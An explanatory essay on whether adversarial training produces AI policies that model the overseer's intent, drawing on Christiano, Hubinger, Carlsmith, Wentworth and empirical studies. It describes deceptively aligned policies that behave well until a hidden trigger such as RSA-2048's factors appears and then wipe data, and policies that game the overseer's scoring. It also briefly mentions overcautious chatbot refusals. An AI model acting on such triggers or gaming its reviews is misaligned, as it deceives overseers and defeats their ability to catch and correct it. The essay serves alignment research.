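# Is modelling the overseer's intent the simplest way to be robust to every adversarial input?

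## Adversarial training, the overseer and the meaning of "simplest"

Adversarial training is a machine-learning method for making a model reliable on inputs chosen to make it fail. A search procedure, called the adversary, looks for inputs on which the model misbehaves. The training process corrects the model on those inputs, and the adversary then searches for inputs on which the corrected model misbehaves. Researchers first developed the method for image classifiers, which can mislabel a picture after a change to its pixels too small for a person to notice. AI safety researchers want to use it to find the situations in which a capable AI system would do serious harm, and to train the harmful behaviour away before those situations arise.

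A policy is a rule that chooses a system's next action based on everything the system has observed so far. If the adversary's search is very thorough, it finds inputs on which policies that rely on shortcuts fail, and training removes those policies. One argument holds that the simplest policy to survive is one that works out what its overseers want and does it. Critics reply that other policies could also survive, and that some may be simpler.

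### The adversary and the model

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote the contest down as a single optimisation problem, of a kind that goes back to the statistician Abraham Wald. For a training set of $n$ images it comes to this:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\; \max_{\delta_i\in\mathcal{S}}\; L(\theta,\, x_i+\delta_i,\, y_i)$$

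Here $x_i$ is one of the images, $y_i$ is its correct label, and $\theta$ is the model's parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the network. The loss $L$ measures how bad the model's answer is, and $\mathcal{S}$ is the set of changes $\delta_i$ the adversary may make to each image, such as all those that alter each pixel by at most a small fixed amount. Reading the formula from the inside out, we see that the adversary picks the change that makes the loss as large as possible, and training adjusts the parameters to make that largest loss, averaged over images, as small as possible.

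In practice, both the adversary and training proceed by small steps. The adversary computes which change in the pixels would raise the loss, moves the image slightly in that direction, brings it back to the nearest permitted image if it is outside $\mathcal{S}$, and repeats. Training then adjusts the parameters to lower the loss on the final image. If the loss ends up close to zero for every change in $\mathcal{S}$, no permitted attack can fool the model. This guarantee covers only changes in $\mathcal{S}$, and the search might miss some harmful ones even there. Mądry and colleagues restarted their search from 100,000 random points around each of several images and found that the final losses were tightly clustered, which suggests that the search was finding roughly the highest loss in $\mathcal{S}$. They acknowledged that this kind of search could miss isolated points with much higher loss.

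Robustness is therefore always relative to some family of attacks. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) defines a language model's robustness as resistance to the worst attack in a stated family, and distinguishes this from how little the output shifts when the input changes slightly.

The restriction to small changes also supplies the correct answers, because a picture of a cat with slightly altered pixels is still a picture of a cat. An unrestricted adversarial input can be anything, and need not resemble any input with a known label, so somebody has to judge the right response to it. *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* (Brown, Carlini and colleagues, 2018) proposed a contest with unrestricted attacks. Defenders would submit a classifier that answers "bird", "bicycle" or "abstain". Attackers, with full access to the classifier's code and parameters,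 could submit any image, and would win if every human judge agreed on what it showed and the classifier gave the opposite answer. The classifier could abstain on any attack, but it had to label 80% of a set of ordinary images correctly, so that it could not win by abstaining on everything.

The contest excluded images on which the judges disagreed. *SCOOTER* (2025) later proposed a definition that likewise assumes the original image has exactly one correct label. That definition is also narrower than "any input at all", because it counts only images made by altering an original. Excluding disputed images and assuming a single label are reasonable choices for pictures of birds, but they leave open how to judge a model's answer when people disagree about what is correct, which matters for less clear-cut tasks.

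Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) write in *Position* that when the field turned to language models, researchers almost always let the adversary use any input, because a harmful answer is unwelcome whatever the prompt. With an image classifier, by contrast, replacing a picture of a cat with one of a dog is not an attack. But "harmful" has no formal definition. Experimenters commonly ask another language model to decide whether an attack succeeded, and an attacker may be able to fool that model too. The paper also reports that human attackers still found more damaging inputs than automated search did. It is a position paper and argues for a particular view, but its premise that the older, easier problem of small perturbations remains largely unsolved is hard to dispute.

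For an agent with a general job, then, the contest looks like this:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \max_{x\in R}\; L_V(\theta, x)$$

$R$ is the set of reachable inputs, meaning inputs the adversary can find or construct. An input is a whole situation, including the instructions, the contents of every document the agent can open and whatever happened earlier. $L_V$ is a loss computed from someone's verdict $V$ on what the agent did. $R$ may be smaller than the set of situations the agent will meet, and $V$ may be mistaken.

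### What the overseer wants and what the overseer rewards

The overseer is the person, group or assisted process that judges the model's behaviour and supplies the training signal. The overseer's intent is what the overseer wants the model to do on a given input. The overseer's verdict is the label or score that the overseer actually gives, including any mistakes.

Suppose an agent is told to clear old files from an office's shared drive. Its overseer is the office manager, who wants to free up space without losing anything that someone still needs. During training, she reviews and scores the agent's work. Four inputs will illustrate the difficulties for the argument.

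- The drive holds an archive under legal hold, which means that the firm must keep it because of a lawsuit. By age and last use it looks like every other abandoned folder. An agent can spare it by way of one learned exception for legal holds, or because the agent has a grasp of why the manager would want it kept, and on this drive nobody could tell the difference.
- A file with a meaningless name holds instrument readings that an engineer will need next month. To the manager it looks worthless. Her intent is that the agent keep it, since someone needs it, but she would score an agent that deleted it well and might mark down one that left it there.
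- Two colleagues disagree about an old draft. One still needs it, the other wants it gone for good reasons of her own, and the manager has never thought about the matter.
- A document on the drive contains the two prime factors of RSA-2048, a very large number from a public factoring challenge. Nobody has published those factors, so no adversary can put this document into a training exercise. An agent could behave perfectly until it sees them and then wipe the drive.

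The RSA-2048 case comes from Paul Christiano. In *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment*, Evan Hubinger points out that a simpler condition would work too, as long as it is easier to recognise than to produce. A date after the end of training would often be enough.

Christiano proposed that training aim for behaviour that is always acceptable, even on adversarial inputs, and Hubinger adopts this standard. Acceptability should be defined so that overseers can be content with a model that always behaves acceptably and performs well on average, and so that requiring it does not make a hard task much harder. Honest mistakes are acceptable, and so is doing nothing of interest. The file-clearing agent may leave a full drive untouched or delete a lunch menu that somebody wanted, but it may not destroy the only copy of the legal archive. Abstaining is likewise acceptable in the bird-and-bicycle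 contest.

This weaker demand makes robustness easier to achieve, but more policies satisfy it. An agent that only ever moves files into a folder from which anyone can restore them will never destroy the archive, even if it has no model of the manager. The claim that robustness requires modelling intent is therefore easier to defend when the standard is doing what the overseer wants than when it is only never doing serious harm.

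### Christiano's question about size

The question in its present form dates from 2018, when Christiano, then a researcher at OpenAI, answered objections about corrigibility from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing critic of attempts to train AI systems to be safe. Astral Codex Ten's *Why Worry About Incorrigible Claude?* defines corrigibility as a tendency to let humans change an AI's values. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) defines it formally. Under this definition, a corrigible agent defers to its overseers, preserves their access to its off switch, tells the truth and has little impact on its surroundings. Strict weights rank these aims and the agent's reward for its task.

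Christiano asked how much bigger a model must be to behave corrigibly on all inputs as well as do its job well. He distinguished this from the question of whether a model that is corrigible in one situation will remain so in a new one. He said his approach did not rely on that kind of generalisation, since the adversary would bring the new situations into training.

Corrigibility and modelling intent are different properties. An agent might never touch its own off switch and still be bad at judging which files people need. But overseers generally want to keep the power to correct their systems, so an agent that acts on what they want will leave them that power. If such an agent is also the smallest one that is robust to the adversary, the answer to Christiano's question is "not much bigger". The comparison of bit counts that supports this answer assumes that the model already knows a good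 deal about people.

According to the exchange, Yudkowsky thought that corrigibility probably has a core simpler than the whole of human values. He objected that training on human-labelled examples would still be very unlikely to find that core, because deference conflicts with how capable minds work. So the two men could have agreed about which policy is shortest and still disagreed about what training would produce.

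### What "simplest" can mean

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith complains in *Simplicity arguments* that discussions of this topic often leave the notion of simplicity vague. Three notions matter here.

Program length is the most theoretical of them. Rewrite the computation that a trained network performs in an ordinary programming language, and ask how short the program can be. This is close to what computer scientists call Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given output on a chosen universal machine. The choice of machine or language affects the answer. For any two languages $A$ and $B$ there is a constant $c_{AB}$, roughly the length of a translator between them, such that for every object $p$

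$$\left|K_A(p)-K_B(p)\right|\le c_{AB}$$

Theorists often ignore the constant, since it stays the same however complex $p$ becomes. Carlsmith is not sure that one may ignore it here, and the file-clearing agent shows why. In a language with a built-in command that returns whether the manager wants a given file kept, a policy that follows her intent takes one line, and a list of forty filing rules takes forty. In a language whose commands read only a file's age, folder and owner, the rules still take forty lines, but the policy that follows her intent must now include a model of the manager, which makes it the longer of the two. The constant that separates the two languages is about the length of that model. A network that has already learned a great deal about people resembles the first language, so it matters whether one measures a policy's description length from nothing or given a world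 model that the network has anyway.

Carlsmith prefers to count the parameters that a network uses to encode a policy, though he leaves open how to count them. This measure doesn't require the imaginary rewriting. It also suggests why training might favour simplicity, because a policy that uses fewer parameters leaves more of them free for other work that earns reward. Of the measures, it is the closest to Christiano's question about how big the model must be. Some dependence on language remains, since one network design may need more parameters than another to encode the same policy.

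The remaining notion of simplicity is the inductive bias of gradient descent, the usual training procedure, which changes the parameters in small steps that reduce the loss. Many policies may fit the same training data equally well, and the inductive bias is whatever makes training arrive at one of them rather than another. Carlsmith cites work by Mingard, which he says he has not looked into deeply, that suggests networks lean towards simpler functions even before training, because random parameter settings produce such functions more often. If that finding holds up, this notion of simplicity partly overlaps with program length, but nobody has shown that the overlap is good enough to decide between two large policies that differ only slightly.

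Carlsmith warns that if "simpler" just means "more probable before seeing the evidence", then simpler outcomes are more likely by definition, and nothing follows about programs or parameters. The claim about intent can run into the same problem. If we define the simplest policy as the one that gradient descent produces, then training finds the simplest policy by definition, but this gives us no reason to think that the policy models the overseer's intent. The argument needs a measure of simplicity that we can apply without first looking at what training produced, and evidence that training favors policies that are simple by that measure.

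Path dependence, the degree to which the final policy depends on the order in which training acquired its parts, complicates this. Suppose the file-clearing agent starts with a rule to delete whatever is more than two years old. The adversary finds the legal archive and training adds an exception, then it finds the payroll records and training adds another. After a thousand such rounds, a model of the manager might be much shorter than the list of exceptions, but no single small step leads from the list to the model. If path dependence is low, training would replace the list with the model anyway, and one could predict the result by comparing finished policies, but if it is high, one has to know the order of training.

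Carlsmith doubts that predictions can ignore the path training takes. If they could, he notes, and if training selected hard for simple goals, a system might end up wanting to maximise hydrogen after training that was all about gold coins, just because hydrogen made the simplest long-term goal. He finds that hard to believe. The same doubt applies to the argument that modelling intent is simplest, which also compares finished policies and tends to leave out how training would reach them.

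### Two readings of "every adversarial input"

Read literally, robustness to every adversarial input means that the overseer has tested every possible input and labelled each one correctly. If each label names the one right action, the labels completely determine behaviour. A gigantic lookup table, a policy that models the manager and a policy with a hidden goal of its own would act identically on every possible drive and differ only in their internals. Simplicity would still be a reason to reject the table, because it is extremely long and a program that generates its entries could be much shorter. But the choice would hardly matter for safety, since all three behave identically on every input.

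No training process comes close to testing every input. A text of 1,000 bits, or about 125 characters, can take some $10^{301}$ different forms. In practice the adversary tests a tiny fraction of inputs, chosen as cleverly as it can, and the policy's internals determine what it does on the rest. Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* considers the case where catastrophic inputs are so rare that a testing team cannot find even one, so a failed search proves little. It proposes treating the team's method as a random process that generates inputs, and estimating the probability that this process would produce a catastrophe without waiting for one to occur.

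Christiano points out in Arbital's *Handling adversarial errors* that training data may not resolve an ambiguity nobody considered, and that a learner can then repeat the same mistake until someone corrects it. Some hypotheses about the world differ wildly from the truth but make the same predictions in almost every case, so evidence rarely counts against them. The agent that waits for the factors of RSA-2048 is a policy of this sort, because no test the adversary can stage would distinguish it from an agent that follows the manager's intent.

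The rival answers disagree only on the realistic reading. An intent-modelling policy would infer what the manager wants and apply that to storage drives unlike any in training. A patchwork would consist of many local rules and exceptions with no single representation of intent behind them, much like the tangle of odd drives and heuristics that Carlsmith describes in *How human like do safe AI motivations need to be*. A reachable-input proxy would follow some other rule that agrees with intent on the inputs the adversary can reach and departs from it elsewhere. A verdict-modelling policy would predict the manager's score and act to get a good one, and so would delete the engineer's readings. A deceptively aligned policy would have its own goal and would clear files exactly as the manager wished for as long as good behaviour in training served that goal.

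## The case that modelling intent is the shortest policy that survives

A crude rule is short, but it fails often, and fixing each failure the adversary finds makes it longer. A policy that works out what the overseer wants is longer at first but then stops growing. The argument for modelling intent builds on this contrast and has five premises.

1. A model that can do a demanding job needs a rich model of the world, whatever ends up guiding its choices.
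2. That world model includes what the overseer wants.
3. Each time the adversary catches a cruder rule failing, training has to add an exception to the rule, and the exception costs bits.
4. Exceptions accumulate, whereas a policy pays only once for a pointer to what the overseer wants. (A pointer is the part of a policy that picks out a concept already in its world model as the thing to act on.)
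5. Among policies that do equally well in training, training favours the shorter one.

If all five hold and the adversary keeps finding failures, the pointer eventually becomes the shortest policy left, and training arrives at it. Christiano, Hubinger and the alignment researcher John Wentworth have each defended parts of this case, though none thinks the conclusion is certain.

Each of the main disputes concerns a different premise. Anyone who doubts that the manager has a settled wish about her colleagues' disputed draft is disputing premise 2, since a world model can't contain a fact that doesn't exist. The reachable-input proxy is a counterexample to the idea behind premise 3, that failures turn into exceptions. Training adds an exception only when the adversary finds the failure, and no adversary can put the factors of RSA-2048 on a practice drive. Verdict-modelling and deceptively aligned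 policies challenge premise 4, because they too add to the policy's length only once, and may add less than a pointer to intent would. People who expect a patchwork deny premise 5, or at least deny that gradient descent can get from a long list of exceptions to a short pointer. Fewer people dispute premise 1, but the argument also requires that robustness not need a much bigger model than the job itself does, and some theorems bear on that.

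### Sixty exceptions

Consider the agent that clears the office drive, with numbers invented for illustration. Its crude rule is to delete anything nobody has opened for two years, and this takes 200 bits, about as much as 25 characters of plain text. Each exception takes 30 bits, enough to single out one folder among a billion. A pointer to what the manager wants takes 2,000 bits, given a world model that already represents her and her wishes. After $n$ exceptions the two lengths are

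$$L_{\text{rule}}(n)=200+30n,\qquad L_{\text{pointer}}=2000$$

and they are equal when

$$n=\frac{2000-200}{30}=60$$

When the adversary finds the legal archive, the rule needs an exception and grows to 230 bits. Another exception, for the payroll records, brings it to 260. At sixty exceptions the two policies are the same length, and with the sixty-first, the pointer to the manager's intent is shorter. The pointer hasn't grown, because the world model already contains the fact that the manager wants her payroll records kept.

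This result depends heavily on the phrase "given a world model", which leaves the length of the model out of the count. If the agent had no other use for a model of the manager and had to spend a million bits building one, the pointer would win only after some 33,400 exceptions. Leaving those bits out is fair if the agent also drafts her letters and settles scheduling quarrels among her staff, since it then needs to understand her anyway, but not if it only clears files. *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, the edited transcript of a talk by Hubinger, makes the same argument more generally. Hubinger assumes that any policy which survives enough adversarial training must understand the world well and be good at planning. Those parts add about the same length to every candidate, so only the length of each candidate's goal is left to compare.

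The other two estimates are just as debatable. Exceptions often share a reason, so one clause can replace several of them. If a 60-bit clause about records the law requires the firm to keep replaces ten separate exceptions, each exception takes 6 bits instead of 30, and the crossing moves from 60 exceptions to 300. Many such clauses would start to resemble parts of a model of the manager, so the line between a well-organised patchwork and an intent-modelling policy may not be sharp. The 2,000-bit estimate for the pointer could be far too high or far too low. If "what the manager wants" were one entry in a list of a billion concepts, 30 bits would pick it out, and the pointer would be shorter than the crude rule even before the adversary had found anything. Carlsmith has argued along these lines that pointers may need few bits. But the pointer could need far more than 2,000 bits if the world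 model contains only scattered facts about her and nothing that gathers them together.

How much a difference in length matters depends on premise 5. If each extra bit halved the chance that training produced a policy, then a policy shorter by a single 30-bit exception would be about a billion times more likely to result, and the switch at sixty exceptions would be abrupt. Nobody has shown that gradient descent prefers shorter policies that strongly. If its preference is weaker, the crude rule could remain the more likely result long after the sixtieth exception.

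### A crossing in small networks

Small networks do show a crossing of this kind. *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (Varma, Shah and colleagues, 2023) studies grokking, in which a network first memorises its training examples and fails on new ones, then, after much more training, suddenly gets the new ones right. The main task was to add two numbers and give the remainder after division by 113, which a network can do by storing answers or by learning a general method. Training included weight decay, a penalty on large parameters, so it favoured whichever mechanism could give confident correct answers with smaller parameters.

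They measured how large the parameters had to be for each mechanism separately. To get networks that only memorised, they trained on random labels, which no general method can fit. The more examples such a network had to store, the larger its parameters had to be for the same confidence. In networks that had found the general method, the required size stayed the same regardless of the number of examples. Storing answers is like adding exceptions and the general method is like the pointer, with parameter size in place of bits. Memorising needs smaller parameters than the general method when there are few examples, about the same size at a critical number of examples, and larger ones beyond that.

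This account led Varma and colleagues to predict an effect they had not seen reported. They took networks that had learned the general method and trained them further on a subset of the same examples. When the subset was smaller than the critical number, the networks went back to memorising and their accuracy on other examples collapsed. If larger systems behave the same way, the argument about intent depends heavily on the order and content of later training. An agent that had learned to follow the manager's wishes under heavy adversarial training might return to the crude rule if its developers then tuned it on a few tidy drives where that rule does well.

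The parallel has limits. The explanation relies on weight decay, although researchers have seen grokking without it. It also assumes that a network can only memorise or learn the general method, whereas Varma and colleagues expect realistic tasks to involve many mechanisms that vary widely in how large their weights must be and in how fast networks learn them. Even on the toy task, the size of the weights varied a good deal with the random starting point, and the memorising networks with the smallest weights had smaller weights than the general ones. Finally, the general method for addition fits every training label, whereas a policy that follows the manager's intent fits her labels only where she made no mistake.

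### Moving the coin

The video game CoinRun, introduced in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018), is the standard illustration of how an adversary gets rid of a crude rule. A character starts at the left of a level, dodges obstacles and earns a reward only by collecting a coin at the far right, so "get the coin" and "go right" earn the same reward on every level. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on such levels and then moved the coin. The agents still dodged obstacles skilfully, but they generally ran past the coin to the end of the level. The paper calls this goal misgeneralization because the agents kept their skill but used it for a different goal.

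An adversary can respond by moving the coin during training. When Langosco and colleagues placed it at random in just 2% of the training levels, the agents became much more likely to go for the coin wherever it was. A replication in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) found that agents trained with the coin anywhere in the last fifth of the level went on to collect it anywhere. Moving the goal worked less well in some other cases. In a maze where a mouse looks for cheese, Langosco and colleagues placed the cheese within a region around the top right corner and gradually enlarged the region. The mouse kept using the corner as a guide until the region was quite large, even though the corner had by then become an unreliable guide to the cheese.

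Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, worked out what a stronger adversary can guarantee. Their adversary picks the levels on which the agent has the most regret, meaning the shortfall between its score and the best possible one. For a policy $\pi$ on a level $\ell$, with $V$ the expected score, the regret is

$$G(\pi;\ell)=\max_{\pi'}V(\pi';\ell)-V(\pi;\ell)$$

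Let scores run from 0 to 1, and suppose ordinary training can stop at any policy whose average score is within 0.05 of the best. If the cheese is away from the corner in only 2% of levels, a mouse that always runs to the corner loses at most 0.02 on average, so training can stop there. An adversary that maximises regret would keep choosing the levels where that mouse fails. Because the agent can see which level it is on, some policy has zero regret on every level. A policy that comes within 0.05 of zero regret against the worst adversary therefore has an expected regret of at most 0.05 on every level, and on every mixture of levels it could meet after training.

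The guarantee covers only levels the adversary can build, and it assumes that the reward is correct on the levels that separate the two goals. In experiments, existing methods for training against regret did better than training on random levels but still sometimes produced agents with the wrong goal. The proofs establish which policies can pass but don't address which of them is simplest. Langosco and colleagues' success with 2% of levels also suggests that ordinary training can do better than its worst case.

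All this supports the claim that crude rules fail against a thorough adversary, but it doesn't yet show that an agent must learn a pointer to the overseer's intent. When the coin moves, an agent can learn to head for anything that looks like a coin, which is a better rule but involves no idea of what the game's designers wanted.

### How a pointer could replace the proxies

Hubinger uses the same game to describe the next step. Early in training, a model picks up proxies, such as running right or heading for whatever sets off a rough coin detector. It also learns how the world works, and he expects this understanding to improve faster than its proxies, because it accounts for most of the early improvement on hard tasks. As an example, he points out that developers of language models, at the time of the talk, spent far more computing power on teaching them to predict text than on shaping their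 behaviour afterwards.

At some point, the world model contains more information about the goal than the proxies do. It might represent real coins accurately because the agent needs that to plan, while the agent's choices still depend on a detector that any yellow disc would set off. If an adversary then scatters yellow discs around the level, the agent loses reward. Gradient descent could correct the detector one disc at a time, or it could connect the world model's representation of real coins to the part of the network that chooses actions. The connection removes every error of this kind at once, and it keeps improving as the world model improves. If the connected representation is the model's understanding of what its trainers want, the result is a pointer to intent.

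Hubinger thinks the change would be gradual. A new circuit that reads the world model would start by influencing the agent's choices slightly, do better than the old proxies, and gain influence as they faded. This partly answers the worry that no small step leads from a list of a thousand exceptions to a model of the manager. The list and the pointer could coexist for a while, and training would only have to shift weight from one to the other. But the new circuit has to be useful before it is complete. If the first thousand bits of a 2,000-bit pointer improve nothing, gradient descent would not favour assembling them.

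Hubinger's own main doubt is about aiming the pointer. A model could point to whatever a particular computer stores, the words of whoever sits in a certain chair, or the wishes of the head of the company, and these agree most of the time. He compares this to a duckling that follows the first thing it sees after hatching. That is usually its mother, but not if a person raised the duckling, and learning more about ducks won't help, because the duckling cares about the first thing it saw. The file-clearing agent might similarly act on the latest message from the manager's account. To expose this, the adversary would have to forge a message, then perhaps have a colleague borrow the manager's login, and training would correct the pointer each time. It is therefore an idealisation to say that training has to set the pointer only once. The corrections should run out sooner than exceptions to a filing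 rule would, but Hubinger thinks the path to the right pointer is long, and he concludes that deception is simpler still.

### How good the model of the overseer has to be

A pointer is of little use if its target is badly wrong, but Christiano argues in *Corrigibility* (2017) that the target can be fairly wrong and still be safe. He uses "corrigible" broadly, for an agent that helps people find out whether they built the right system and correct it if they didn't, keeps them informed, and leaves them in control. His proposed agent acts on its overseer's short-term preferences, including those about the agent itself, so it needs no special mechanism to make it turn off when the overseer presses the off button.

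He argues that rough knowledge is enough for this. An agent that understands the office manager poorly can still predict that she wants it to stop when she tells it to, and that she doesn't want it to lie to her. It might well delete the engineer's readings, since knowing to keep them takes a detailed understanding of who needs what. But it would tell her what it had deleted, and it wouldn't interfere if she restored the file. Rough knowledge is therefore much more useful for avoiding serious harm than for always doing what she wants.

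Yudkowsky had objected that such predictions seem easy only from a human point of view. Christiano replied that, given a description of a plan, judging whether it misleads someone is objectively easy compared with devising a plan that misleads them. The drive example makes this plausible. To get a deletion past the manager by relying on her ignorance, an agent must predict that she will take the file for junk and know that it isn't. It then has nearly everything it needs to see that she is being misled. This is a strong reason to think that an agent clever enough to deceive her also has the concept of being misled. But having the concept doesn't determine how the agent will use it, because a deceiver needs it as much as an honest agent does.

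Christiano adds that agents get better at predicting the overseer as they become more capable, so if near-term systems predict well enough to be corrigible, their more capable successors will too. This would be an advantage, since many other safety properties might weaken as capability grows. But it depends on what the agent predicts. In the concrete version he discusses, the agent predicts the overseer's answer to a question like "how happy would you be if I did this?" If the agent asked the manager about deleting a file with a meaningless name, she would say she would be very happy. A more capable agent would predict that answer more reliably, and the engineer would still lose her readings.

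Christiano also argues that small errors tend to correct themselves. An agent that knows the overseer's preferences only approximately can still predict that she would want the approximation improved, so it will help improve it, and if it builds a successor, it will try to make one that fits her preferences better. He calls the range of preferences that lead to this a broad basin of attraction. He argues that an agent that cooperates only because its own long-term values match the overseer's would instead have a reason to resist correction if the match were slightly off, and the two would become adversaries. If the basin exists, premise 4 is easier to satisfy, because training only has to get the pointer approximately right and the agent will help with the rest. Christiano grants that some small changes to a mind would surely move it out of the basin, and that his picture is informal. Evidence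 is also scarce, and Max Harms, who proposes making corrigibility an agent's only goal, told Robert Wiblin in an interview that essentially no empirical work has tested his proposal.

Christiano says that these claims mostly concern situations like those in training. He leaves the reliability of the agent's predictions elsewhere to other methods, of which he finds adversarial training the most plausible. He also accepts that learned corrigibility doesn't adequately protect against robustness failures. His claims therefore make premise 2 more believable and suggest that the pointer adds little to the policy's length, but they aren't evidence that adversarial training will produce a pointer.

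### Whether learners find human values by themselves

Premise 2 is almost trivially true on one reading. As Wentworth observes in *Alignment By Default* (2020), a simulation of every molecule in a group of people would contain everything there is to know about their values. But it wouldn't help anyone act on those values, because nothing in it marks which arrangements of molecules amount to a value. The description of where the values are in the model, which he calls their embedding, has to be short. By this standard, the 2,000 bits in the office drive example measure how conveniently a network happens to arrange what it has learned.

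Wentworth bases his optimism on how image networks represent trees. A molecular simulation of a forest has the same problem, yet image networks of many designs, trained on different data, end up with a single neuron, or a simple combination of a few, that responds to trees. He thinks this happens because "tree" is a natural abstraction, a concept that summarises whatever about an object matters to things far away from it. A tree's presence can affect things across the valley, but the exact position of each molecule in its trunk makes no difference to them. A network with limited capacity can't track every molecule, so it benefits from storing the summary. Human values have messy origins, but they could still be a natural abstraction, since trees are also products of a haphazard evolutionary history. He thinks people have values in roughly the way that trees have branching patterns, and he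 gives about a 70% chance that a broad class of systems trained to predict would end up with a simple embedding of human values.

That estimate concerns the values of people in general. What one office manager wants done with one drive is narrower, but no network will have learned it before it starts working for her. A pointer would have to pick out something like "what the person I work for wants", and the network would then have to work out what that is from her messages, her job and the state of the drive. Texts about people are full of people working out what somebody else wants, so a network trained on them may well learn this general concept. The evidence about trees in pictures supports this only by distant analogy.

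A network may also have the concept without acting on it. Wentworth imagines a second stage of training in which people label what they want. Labels are always an imperfect proxy, so a learner that models the labelling process exactly will fit them better than one that models human values. He therefore hopes for labels that are good enough for the network to do well by using its existing model of human values, but too poor for it to work out how they were produced. He warns that there may be no level of quality that meets both conditions. Given a simple embedding, he puts the chance that this approach succeeds at 10 to 20%. His overall estimate is about 10%, and perhaps half that over the longer run, when AI systems design their successors. He thinks the most likely failure is a system that training has optimised to look as if it is doing what people want.

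This caveat complicates the argument from counting exceptions. The adversary must find a great many failures before the crude rule becomes longer than the pointer, and each failure adds a label, often from a strange situation in which the overseer is more likely than usual to be wrong. The intent-modelling policy needs an exception for every wrong label that training enforces, and the labels together provide more and more evidence of how the overseer judges. The search that makes the filing rule too long to survive could therefore also push the training data outside Wentworth's window, unless the manager's mistakes are very rare or too irregular for any policy to learn to predict.

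## The case that training produces a patchwork of heuristics

Gradient descent makes small changes to an existing network to reduce the loss on the current inputs. It never compares a complete model of the overseer's intent with a complete list of exceptions. People who expect a patchwork therefore think that training will keep repairing whatever rules the network started with, and that a model of the overseer's intent will never replace them, however short it might be.

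On the office drive, the agent first learns whichever rule of thumb cuts the loss fastest, such as the two-year rule. When that rule leads it to delete the legal archive, many changes to the network would prevent a repeat. The agent could learn why firms keep records and use that knowledge in its choices, or it could just become less likely to delete folders with "litigation" in the name. The second change needs only a slight adjustment to parameters already in use, so gradient descent probably finds it first. After that, the agent handles the archive correctly, so training on the archive no longer pushes it to learn anything about the manager.

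The gain from a unifying model also shrinks as the rules improve. Suppose the crude rule fails on 100 drives in every 1,000, and a half-built model of the manager would correct 50 of those failures. Once patches have fixed the most common failures, perhaps only 4 drives in 1,000 still go wrong, and the same half-built model corrects 2. If it also mishandles 3 drives that the patches get right, gradient descent will push against it.

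A thorough adversary weakens this last step because it keeps presenting the four drives that fail, which keeps the loss high. But another patch would also lower the loss. The claims about small repairs and shrinking gains rest on reasoning about how gradient descent works, as does Hubinger's account of a pointer that gradually displaces the old proxies. Experiments more directly support the claim that rules of thumb form early.

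### Twenty kinds of failure

The patchwork may even be the shorter policy. The calculation in which the pointer wins after sixty exceptions charges 30 bits for each failure, but attacks often resemble one another. Suppose the adversary finds 5,000 drives on which the crude rule fails, and they fall into 20 kinds, such as payroll records, documents under legal hold and files that another program needs. One clause for each kind deals with them all:

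$$L_{\text{patchwork}}=200+20\times 30=800$$

The pointer still takes 2,000 bits to specify, so even a training process that selected only for short descriptions would keep the patchwork. The rich world model that shortens the pointer also shortens the patchwork's clauses, since an agent that already has the concept of a legal hold needs few bits to refer to one.

The dispute then depends on whether new kinds of failure keep appearing. Let $k(n)$ be the number of kinds among the first $n$ attacks. The two policies are equally long at $k=60$. If the kinds run out at 20, the pointer is always longer. If a new kind appears each time the number of attacks doubles, then $k=\log_2 n$, and the policies become equally long only after $2^{60}$ attacks, or about $10^{18}$. If $k=\sqrt{n}$, this takes only 3,600 attacks. These curves are invented, and it is hard to say which is closest to how a capable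 agent can go wrong. However, Go programs have lost to new attacks after their developers retrained them against old ones.

The answer also depends on what overseers ask for. There may well be only twenty ways to do serious harm to an office's files, but there are probably far more ways to disappoint its manager. Training is therefore most likely to produce a patchwork when overseers require only acceptable behaviour. A patchwork with a heuristic for every kind of serious harm meets that standard, but it can fail if one kind is missing. Heuristics can also be too broad, as when a chatbot refuses a harmless question because it sounds like a dangerous one.

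### Arithmetic by partial rules

Arithmetic is a useful test of whether real networks learn patchworks of heuristics, because a short exact rule exists. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied how four language models complete sums such as 226 − 68. To find which components mattered, they ran a model on one sum, replaced a single component's activity with its activity on a different sum, and measured how far the answer shifted. In Llama3-8B, the components they identified accounted for 96% of the model's performance on average. In the later layers, about 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5%, were enough to get sums right.

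Most of these neurons responded to a simple pattern. One was active on subtractions with answers between 150 and 180, and it raised the score of numbers in that range. Others responded to patterns such as an even first number. The problem 226 − 68 fits many of these patterns, and the neurons for each one add a little to the score of 158, which together makes 158 the answer. Nikankin and colleagues call this a bag of heuristics. They could assign 91% of the important neurons to types defined by such patterns. When they disabled all the neurons of one type, accuracy on problems that fitted its pattern fell by an average of 29 percentage points from about 95%, and it fell less on other problems.

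They also examined versions of another model, Pythia-6.9B, saved between steps 23,000 and 143,000 of its training. The first of these was the earliest version they found to be good at arithmetic. The final heuristics accumulated gradually, and at each stage the ones already present supplied on average 79% of the heuristics' total contribution to accuracy. Disabling just 25 relevant neurons per layer brought accuracy close to zero at every stage, so they saw no sign that the heuristics had replaced a separate method or were about to be replaced by one. Nikankin and colleagues suggest that models learn heuristics early and then reinforce them, perhaps overfitting to their first simple strategies.

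This is good evidence that gradient descent can settle on many partial rules where one exact rule would do. But the training involved no adversary. The models learned from ordinary text, where a wrong sum is penalised only slightly, and nobody trained them on the sums they got wrong. They also read a number such as 226 as a single symbol, which hides the digits that the schoolbook method uses. Nikankin and colleagues acknowledge that models that read one digit at a time might behave differently, and that researchers chose the categories of heuristic by looking for patterns people can recognise.

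### One mechanism for many tasks

More recent research has found more unity than the phrase "bag of heuristics" suggests. In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) studied how Llama-3.1-8B works out which month comes six months after August. The model adds six and eight to get fourteen, then converts fourteen to February. It uses the same adding mechanism for weekdays, hours and plain numbers, rather than separate rules for months. When they copied the internal result of 6 + 8 into an unrelated question about months, the model usually answered "February". They traced the addition to 28 neurons in one layer. These neurons form clusters, each tracking the sum in cycles of a particular length, such as 2, 5 or 10.

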